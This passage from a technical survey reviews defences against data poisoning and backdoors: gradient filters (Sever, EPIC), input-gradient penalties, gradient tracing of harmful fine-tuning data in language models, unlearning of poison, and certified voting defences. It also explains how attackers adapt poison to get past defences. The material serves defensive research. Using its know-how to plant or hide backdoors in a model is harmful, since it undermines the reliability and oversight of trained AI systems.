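This method is well suited to detecting gradient cancelling, because at a 3% budget the poison's average gradient must be 33 times as long as the clean average. Suppose there are 100 clean and 3 poisoned examples. In one direction, the clean gradients have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and each poisoned gradient is −33.3. In every other direction, the clean gradients have the same spread and the poisoned ones are zero. The variance is then about 58 in the poisoned direction and 24 in the others, so Sever scores the examples along the poisoned direction, giving each poisoned example about 1,110 and a typical clean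 one 26. But if the clean gradients had a standard deviation of 10 in some other direction, the variance there would be 97, and Sever would score the examples along that direction instead of the poisoned one.

Lu and colleagues tested Sever and two other defences against gradient cancelling on MNIST. An influence filter removes the examples with the highest influence scores. MaxUp, a form of augmentation, trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each example. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at a 3% budget.

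| Victim | No defence | Influence filter | MaxUp | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 21.99 | 22.59 | 12.81 |
| Multilayer network | 6.10 | 5.59 | 6.08 | 3.22 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 8.57 | 9.39 | 5.55 |

Sever prevented between 42% and 47% of the damage, and the other two defences prevented little. Sever was less effective when the attacker added more poison. When there was as much poison as clean data, the convolutional network lost 21.05 points with Sever and 23.80 without a defence.

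Sever also helped less when the poison stayed within the range of the clean data, presumably because the poison's gradients stood out less. At a 3% budget, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss only from 5.87 to 4.36 points. In these tests, Sever removed a share of the data equal to the poison budget, which a real defender would not know. Lu and colleagues did not report how much Sever lowers accuracy when the data are clean.

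### Limiting what each example can do

A victim can also change the training instead of the data. For example, they can cap the length of each example's gradient at a limit C, average the gradients over the batch, and add random noise. With a learning rate η and a batch of B examples, each example then contributes at most ηC/B to the change in the weights in one step.

Gradient clipping is, in principle, a serious obstacle to gradient cancelling. If every gradient is limited to length C, 3% poison can cancel the average clean gradient only if it is no longer than 0.03C. Lu and colleagues did not test this defence. Gradient matching depends less on length because it aligns only the directions of gradients, which clipping does not change.

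In adversarial poisoning, the defender creates new poison during training and adds it to the batches, so that the network learns to resist it. This takes much more computation than ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues propose EPIC, a method that needs less computation and drops examples with isolated gradients. They found that only about 8% of 500 poisoned images made by gradient matching were needed to attack a network trained from scratch. About 90% of the images made by bullseye polytope were effective against a frozen network, where the poison has fewer dimensions to match. The effective images started as different photographs, and their gradients moved towards the target's along different paths, so these gradients resembled neither each other nor those of their own class.

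After a warm-up period, EPIC repeats the following steps at regular intervals:

1. For each example, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which costs little more than calculating the loss.
2. In each class, choose a set of central examples that keeps the distances from all examples to their nearest central one small.
3. Assign every example to its nearest central example.
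4. Drop any central example that has no other example assigned to it.

Suppose four examples in a class have gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the victim chooses two central ones. The best choices are 0.2 and 2.0. The first three examples form a group around 0.2, while 2.0 is alone, so EPIC drops it. EPIC can also drop a rare but genuine image for being isolated, which is why the method reduces accuracy somewhat.

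Yang and colleagues compared these defences on 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, each with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by at most 8 brightness levels. The table gives the attack's success rate and the ResNet-18's test accuracy after 40 and 200 passes over the data. It shows adversarial poisoning at the middle of three strengths and EPIC at the mildest.

| Defence | Success, 40 passes | Accuracy, 40 passes | Success, 200 passes | Accuracy, 200 passes |
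|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 45% | 94.95% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21% | 91.86% | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.13% | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.20% | 11% | 90.88% |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | 2% | 70.34% | 2% | 80.71% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 1% | 90.67% | not tested | not tested |
| EPIC | 2.7% | 90.92% | 2.3% | 92.50% |

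Clipping and noise lowered the network's accuracy by 14 to 22 points and cut the attack's success rate to roughly the rate at which such an inaccurate network would pick the attacker's label by chance. Adversarial poisoning and EPIC gave similar protection but lowered accuracy by only about two points. With 40 passes, adversarial poisoning took two hours and EPIC 22 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

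Without a defence, longer training made the attack more successful. He et al. had suggested the opposite to explain why gradient matching did less well in their tests, so the effect of training length remains unsettled. In any case, a defence that works in a short training run may not work in a long one.

EPIC also worked against other targeted attacks. Bullseye polytope's success rate on a frozen network fell from 86% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the same attack fell from four successes in ten trials to none, while accuracy fell from 61.80% to 57.50%. The backdoor attack Sleeper Agent was harder to stop, with its success rate falling from 78.54% to 11.55% and accuracy dropping by about six points.

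Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, EPIC keeps the training loss close to what it would be on the full dataset. The proof concerns how well the network fits the data, so it does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

### Making the network less sensitive to its input

A backdoor trigger works because a small change to the input changes the answer. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

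average of ℓ + (κ/2) ‖∇_x ℓ‖²,

where ∇_x ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Granziol proves, for a kernel model that stands in for a very wide network, that the penalty always reduces how well the model can fit its data. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the same mechanism as the protection.

The experiments used backdoors made without optimisation, by adding a small mark to images and changing their labels. In one test with 2% poison, data augmentation and a strong penalty, the backdoor worked 6.63% of the time after 90 passes over the data, and clean accuracy was 75.17%. After 450 passes, clean accuracy had risen to 79.05% and the backdoor's success rate to 70.68%. A weaker penalty gave almost the same results after only 90 passes, with clean accuracy of 79.18% and a backdoor success rate of 71.96%. Much of the apparent protection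 may therefore have come from unfinished training.

Augmentation alone did not stop these backdoors, though it helped when combined with the penalty. The theory also limits how well a defender can detect a backdoor from the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. The trace a backdoor leaves there grows with the square of its effect, so halving the effect quarters the trace. Granziol proves that in some cases even a fully effective backdoor leaves almost no trace.

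### Why tests on fixed attacks can mislead

In most of these experiments, the attacker optimised the poison against an undefended network. Yang and colleagues mainly used poisoned datasets that the attacks' creators had already published, which makes the comparison reproducible but means the attacker could not adapt to the defence. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the defence detects a side effect of one attack.

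Attackers who anticipate a defence can weaken it. Koh and his co-authors designed their attacks on a spam classifier to get past data filters, and none of the five filters they tried prevented serious damage. Data augmentation seemed to protect well against gradient matching until Geiping and colleagues accounted for it when computing the poison.

Yang and colleagues argue that adapting an attack to EPIC would take too much computation or make the poison less effective. They did not test this, and they say that one possible kind of adaptation deserves further study. The 2.3% in the table therefore measures how EPIC performs against existing poison, not against an attacker who knew about it.

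### Tracing harmful fine-tuning data in language models

Gradients can reveal harmful training text that looks harmless to a reader. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) studied models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored each training example by comparing its gradient with the gradients of those harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a closely matched secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, against 50% by chance.

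These percentages are less impressive if harmful examples are rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, discarding the highest-scoring 20% of a dataset would catch about three-quarters of the harmful examples at the Mistral rate, but only a third at the Qwen rate.

To make the method fast enough for large datasets, Reddy and colleagues left out the inverse Hessian and calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. They could then process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned three families of models on the rest. This reduced the success of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%, while scores on general tests mostly held steady or improved. The experiment shows that gradient filters can work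 at this scale, but it does not show that they would find deliberate poison, because no attacker had planted the removed examples.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) tested a defence against deliberate poisoning. The attacker changed summaries in datasets used to fine-tune summarisation models, for example by reversing their sentiment, inserting toxic language or altering facts. The defender used an approximation to the inverse Hessian to estimate each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checked the most influential examples for such changes. Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. The checks were tailored to the attacker's aims, and the attacker did not use numerical optimisation to create the poison, so a subtler attack might be harder to find.

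### Removing poison from a trained model

A defender who finds poison after training can delete it and retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model. With machine unlearning, the defender instead adjusts the trained weights to try to get the same result.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method was given a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison.

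The simplest method, further training on the clean data, nearly repaired the damage from gradient cancelling. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after ten further passes, for three shares of poisoned data. Retraining without the poisoned data gave an accuracy of 89.24%.

| Method | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
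| Further training on clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |

SCRUB uses the old network as a teacher for the repaired one. The paper describes SCRUB as failing completely against this attack, but by these figures it recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to 2.5% poison. The attack also caused an unusually large drop in accuracy here, almost 20 points, compared with 13.73 points at a slightly larger poison budget in Lu and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

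Targeted and backdoor poison was harder to remove. Pawelczyk and colleagues applied gradient matching to 1.5% of CIFAR-10 and planted a backdoor in GPT-2 while fine-tuning it on film reviews. No removal method matched retraining in either case, and further training on clean data typically left the attack working, though overall accuracy was good.

The earlier two-feature model of a backdoor shows why. After 250 poisoned examples, its weight for ordinary content is w₁ = 1 and its weight for the trigger is w₂ = −1.84. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so further training on them never changes w₂. Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples raises their loss and moves w₂ back towards zero. But those examples also contain ordinary content, so w₁ rises by the same amount. When w₂ reaches zero, w₁ is 2.84, and the model's answers to clean inputs are nearly three times as large as they should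 be.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple regression models. The change needed to undo the poison was almost perpendicular to the updates from clean data. It was also larger than the change needed to forget randomly chosen clean examples, so a method with little computing time might not change the model enough.

They also showed that a common test of unlearning can miss what remains. This test checks whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the deleted examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead added random noise ξ, with standard deviation σ, to some training images and later calculated

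⟨∇_x ℓ, ξ⟩ / (σ‖∇_x ℓ‖)

on the original images. If no trace of the noise remains in the model, this quantity averages zero. Most methods did well on the common test, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the poisoned images' influence.

Other studies report more mixed results. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reported that unlearning reduced the damage from flipped labels but never removed all of it. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the type of attack, and that one method could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

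Thota and Nilizadeh had better results with gradient ascent. It restored 85.3% of their summarisation models' original behaviour on average, used a sixth to a quarter of the computing resources needed for retraining, and barely changed the standard quality scores. Against attackers who tried to avoid detection, it restored 78–82%. These results are consistent with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who asked whether unlearning could match retraining, because a recovery of 85% would fall short of that standard.

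Defenders will rarely identify every poisoned example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, identifying 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough. Even a model retrained without those examples learned the bad behaviour from the remaining 20%, which would be just 100 examples in a dataset of 50,000.

Retraining is therefore not always the best remedy. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for other data. It removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples, probably because all the poisoned examples relied on the same weights. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined this method and cut its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

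### Do defences exploit the attacker's difficulties?

A victim can make training harder to predict by using random augmentation, adding noise to gradients or keeping the network's architecture secret. In tests, these defences have given only partial protection. Yang and colleagues report that gradient matching has worked against both augmentation and training with clipped, noisy gradients. An unfamiliar architecture greatly reduced the attack's success, but the reduction was much smaller once the attacker included that architecture among the surrogates.

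A defence might also make training harder to differentiate. EPIC and Sever's removal step each either keep an example or drop it, and a tiny change in the data can reverse that decision. The metagradient describes only gradual effects, so it would miss such an abrupt change.

The metagradient attack on ResNet-9 is the closest test of this idea. The attacker computed the poison on a specially smoothed network, without differentiating through the standard one, and the poison kept most of its effect on the standard network. A defence that is hard to differentiate may therefore offer little protection if an attacker can compute the poison on a smoother surrogate. The tests of Sever and EPIC do not show whether this is true, because they used attacks such as gradient cancelling and gradient matching, which do not differentiate through training.

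## Can a defender prove that poisoning will fail?

A defender can prove that poisoning will fail, but so far only for small amounts of poison, simple models or training methods that reduce accuracy. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, a vote among 50 networks provably withstands the addition or removal of any nine training images. Without poisoning, the vote classifies only 70% of test images correctly.

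A certificate covers every attack within its budget, not only those that have been tested, so it has to hold even against an attacker who solves the bilevel problem perfectly.

Some certificates bound how far poisoning can reduce a model's average accuracy. Others apply to a single test input and give the number of training examples an attacker could change without changing the model's prediction. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least that many changes. An input without a certificate may still be safe, because most methods underestimate how many changes a prediction can withstand.

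### A limit for convex models

Steinhardt and colleagues pair a filter with an upper limit on the damage. The limit comes from U(w), the expression that their zero-sum attack minimises. U(w) is the loss on the clean data at weights w, plus ε times the largest loss at any point that passes the filter.

For any weights w, the total loss is at most U(w), whatever poison the attacker chooses. The victim's training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the victim's total loss is also at most U(w), and so is its loss on the clean data. Every value of U is therefore an upper bound on the victim's loss, and the defender can tighten the bound by searching for weights where U is small.

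Like the attack, the limit assumes that the loss on test data is close to the loss on the clean training data. It also assumes that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter to the model. With 30% poison, the limit on test error was 7% for distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, and 10% for distinguishing dogs from fish. Actual attacks caused test error of 4% or less.

Those limits apply to a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which a real defender does not know. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. This happened because the poison moved the estimated centres, which also moved the filter's boundaries. At budgets of 5% or less, the researchers could still certify both datasets.

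The proof fails for a deep network because it assumes that training finds the lowest total loss. Poison could steer training into a local minimum where the loss is higher than U(w). Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is invalid for nonconvex losses.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid this problem with a proof that makes no assumption about how a network responds to its data. The method has three steps:

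1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and divide it by k. The remainder determines which of k parts the example joins.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Let every network classify the test input, and return the class with the most votes.

The first step assigns each example to a part using a hash of that example alone, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others. If the defender instead assigned examples by their position in the dataset, one insertion near the start could move every later example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. Any network whose part has not changed then comes out identical.

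Suppose that 34 of 50 networks vote "cat", 11 vote "dog" and 5 vote for something else. One added or removed example can change one network's vote. After 11 such changes, "cat" still leads by 23 to 22, but 12 changes can put "dog" ahead by 23 to 22. The certificate for this image is therefore 11. In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead, rounded down. If a tie would go to the other class, the lead is reduced by one vote before halving.

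Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may join a different part and so affect two networks. A certificate of 11 therefore covers any five altered images. The certificate can also cover backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on networks trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

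The table gives results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. The third column shows the number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Dataset | Networks | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy of the vote | Clean accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
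| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |

With k networks, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a large certificate needs many networks, each of which learns from very little data. On MNIST, 20 images per network are enough for a useful vote, but increasing the number of networks from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-10 left each with 200 images and worsened both the accuracy and the certificate.

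On CIFAR-10, the voting defence reduces clean accuracy by more than the metagradient attack reduces accuracy. After the attack, a ResNet-9 was still eight points more accurate than the vote is on clean data. The two experiments used different architectures, but a defender worried only about overall accuracy would have little reason to use the vote.

The guarantee lowers accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn features from all the images without labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 such networks tolerated 392 flipped labels at a clean accuracy of 89.02%. For the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, presumably because the images of these two digits form clear groups even without labels.

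Later refinements brought modest gains. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the certified share of test images by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, while keeping clean accuracy the same.

### The vote against gradient cancelling

Lu and colleagues tested the vote against gradient cancelling on MNIST, with a budget ε of 0.8%. They chose this budget because it is close to the one at which half of the test images have certificates. The table compares the test accuracy of a single model with that of a vote among 1,200 models.

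| Victim | Single model, clean | Vote, clean | Single model, poisoned | Vote, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| Multilayer network | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |

Voting reduced the damage from the poison by about 40% in all three cases. But the poisoned vote was more accurate than the poisoned single model only for logistic regression. For the two neural networks it was less accurate, because splitting the data had lowered accuracy more than the attack did.

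### Random samples and added noise

A defender can also train many models on random samples of the data and use the class that gets the most votes. If each model trains on 1,000 draws from 50,000 examples, nine of which the attacker has replaced, the chance that a sample contains any of the nine is 1 − (1 − 9/50,000)^1,000, or about 16.5%. The poison can lower the winning class's vote share by at most 16.5 percentage points and raise another's by the same amount, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 33 points. The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

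This calculation holds whatever the attacker puts in place of the nine examples. If each poisoned image may differ only slightly from the original, the defender can also add random noise to the training images, which makes clean and poisoned versions hard to tell apart. Noise alone has given very weak certificates. Levine and Feizi cite a method whose best result for the digits 1 and 7 covered a total change of two pixels across the whole training set.

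*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines sampling with noise. Its certificates set separate limits on the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the change to the test input. The proof bounds how far the poison can shift the distribution of the randomised datasets, then calculates the worst effect of such a shift on the vote. The proof holds for any training method, convex or not.

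Differential privacy, a property of randomised training methods, provides a similar guarantee. In its simplest form, it ensures that changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^c. Changing r examples changes it by at most a factor of e^(rc). If c is 0.01 and the expected accuracy is 90%, then 50 changed examples cannot lower it below 90% × e^(−0.5), or about 55%. Private training usually clips gradients and adds noise to them, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues those measures lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

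### Following the weights through training

Voting and noise both change how the victim trains. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead certify ordinary gradient descent, by calculating a range for every weight that no permitted poison can push it out of:

1. Start with both ends of each range at the weight's initial value.
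2. For each batch, find the smallest and largest value that each entry of the gradient could take, given any weights within the ranges and any permitted poison.
3. Move the lower end of each range by the largest possible gradient and the upper end by the smallest.
4. After training, check whether the predicted class scores higher than every other class for all weights within the final ranges.

If the poison can be anything at all, the victim also has to clip each example's gradient, since otherwise the ranges could be infinite.

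The ranges are valid for nonconvex losses, but they can grow very quickly. If the attacker can choose any poisoned label between −2 and 0 in the earlier regression model (curvature 6, learning rate 0.1), the weights that training can reach after ten steps span about 0.33, but the calculated range is about 36 wide. The third step of the calculation subtracts the largest gradient, which occurs at the upper end of the range, from the lower end, although no weight can be at both ends at once. This multiplies the width by 1.6 at every training step, whereas real differences between weights shrink to 0.4 times their size.

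So the ranges can grow rapidly even when the loss is convex and training is stable. The method also picks the most harmful examples separately for each weight, which no single attack could do. Sosnin and colleagues found that the guarantees were weaker for wider or deeper networks and at higher learning rates. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual.

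The largest tests of this method adapted pretrained networks. One retrained the dense layer of a small convolutional network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000. An attacker had to mislabel about 600 scans per batch to lower the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before retraining. Another test retrained the dense layers of PilotNet, which predicts steering angles for a car. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never did better than partition voting, but voting required 3,000 models, while this method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

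### Exact answers for small and very wide models

A defender can calculate a tighter limit on the damage from poisoning by keeping the exact link between weights and gradients. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) do this with mixed-integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* puts the entire training run into one such problem. Each solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also calculates a limit that no attack can exceed. When the strongest attack found reaches that limit, the defender knows the worst case exactly.

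This is practical only for tiny problems. The experiments used linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which label-flipping attack was best only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. The range-based methods, which need less computation, certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proved that finding exactly how many flips a prediction can survive is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. The defender therefore faces much the same computational barrier as an attacker looking for the best possible poison.

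The neural tangent kernel, which data owners have used to compute unlearnable noise, can also make the defender's problem convex. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used this equivalence to certify networks for graph data against altered features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) did the same for flipped labels, but the calculation could handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

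Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the label version fast enough for CIFAR-10. They regularise the support vector machine so strongly that every training example has equal influence, whatever its label. With two classes, the prediction for a test image x_t is then the sign of

Σ y_i k(x_i, x_t),

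where each label y_i is 1 or −1. Suppose five training examples contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, for a total of 1.1. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the best attack starts with the largest. One flip lowers the total to 0.3 and a second lowers it to −0.3. The prediction therefore survives any one flip but not every pair.

With this method, a single model kept some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined exact certificates with voting, because the standard proof understates the safety of a network that needs several flips to change its vote. In one setting, ten partitions tolerated a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions of the same kind of model. Both figures are below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi's vote had tolerated with different models.

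The network in the CIFAR-10 tests was also very simple. It had one infinitely wide, linear hidden layer on top of features from a separate pretrained network. For a network of finite width, the certificate is only approximate, with an error that shrinks as the width grows.

### Certified budgets and successful attacks

On CIFAR-10, the certificate for nine additions or removals covers four altered images. Gradient matching succeeded in about 70% of trials on ten easy targets when it altered 50 images, and in about 79% of trials in a larger test when it altered 500. These attacks altered about 12 and 125 times as many images as the certificate covers. However, they targeted single networks, whereas the certificate protects a vote, so the comparison does not show how many altered images would defeat the vote.

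In the MNIST test with 0.8% poison, the vote among convolutional networks had a certified accuracy of about 47%, while its accuracy under gradient cancelling was about 94%. The strongest possible attack would leave an accuracy somewhere between the two. Part of the gap comes from cautious assumptions. The proof assumes that the attacker can prepare a different poisoned dataset for every test image, whereas an accuracy-lowering attack has to use one dataset for all of them. It also assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a network. The rest of the gap may be due to the attack, since stronger poison could exist.

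Certificates give the strongest guarantees against flipped labels, which do little harm to deep networks when chosen at random. Their guarantees are weakest against optimised images, which do the most harm. Certificates are also far from covering language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To guarantee safety against that many additions, a vote would need at least 500 separately trained models that all agreed, each learning from about one five-hundredth of the text.
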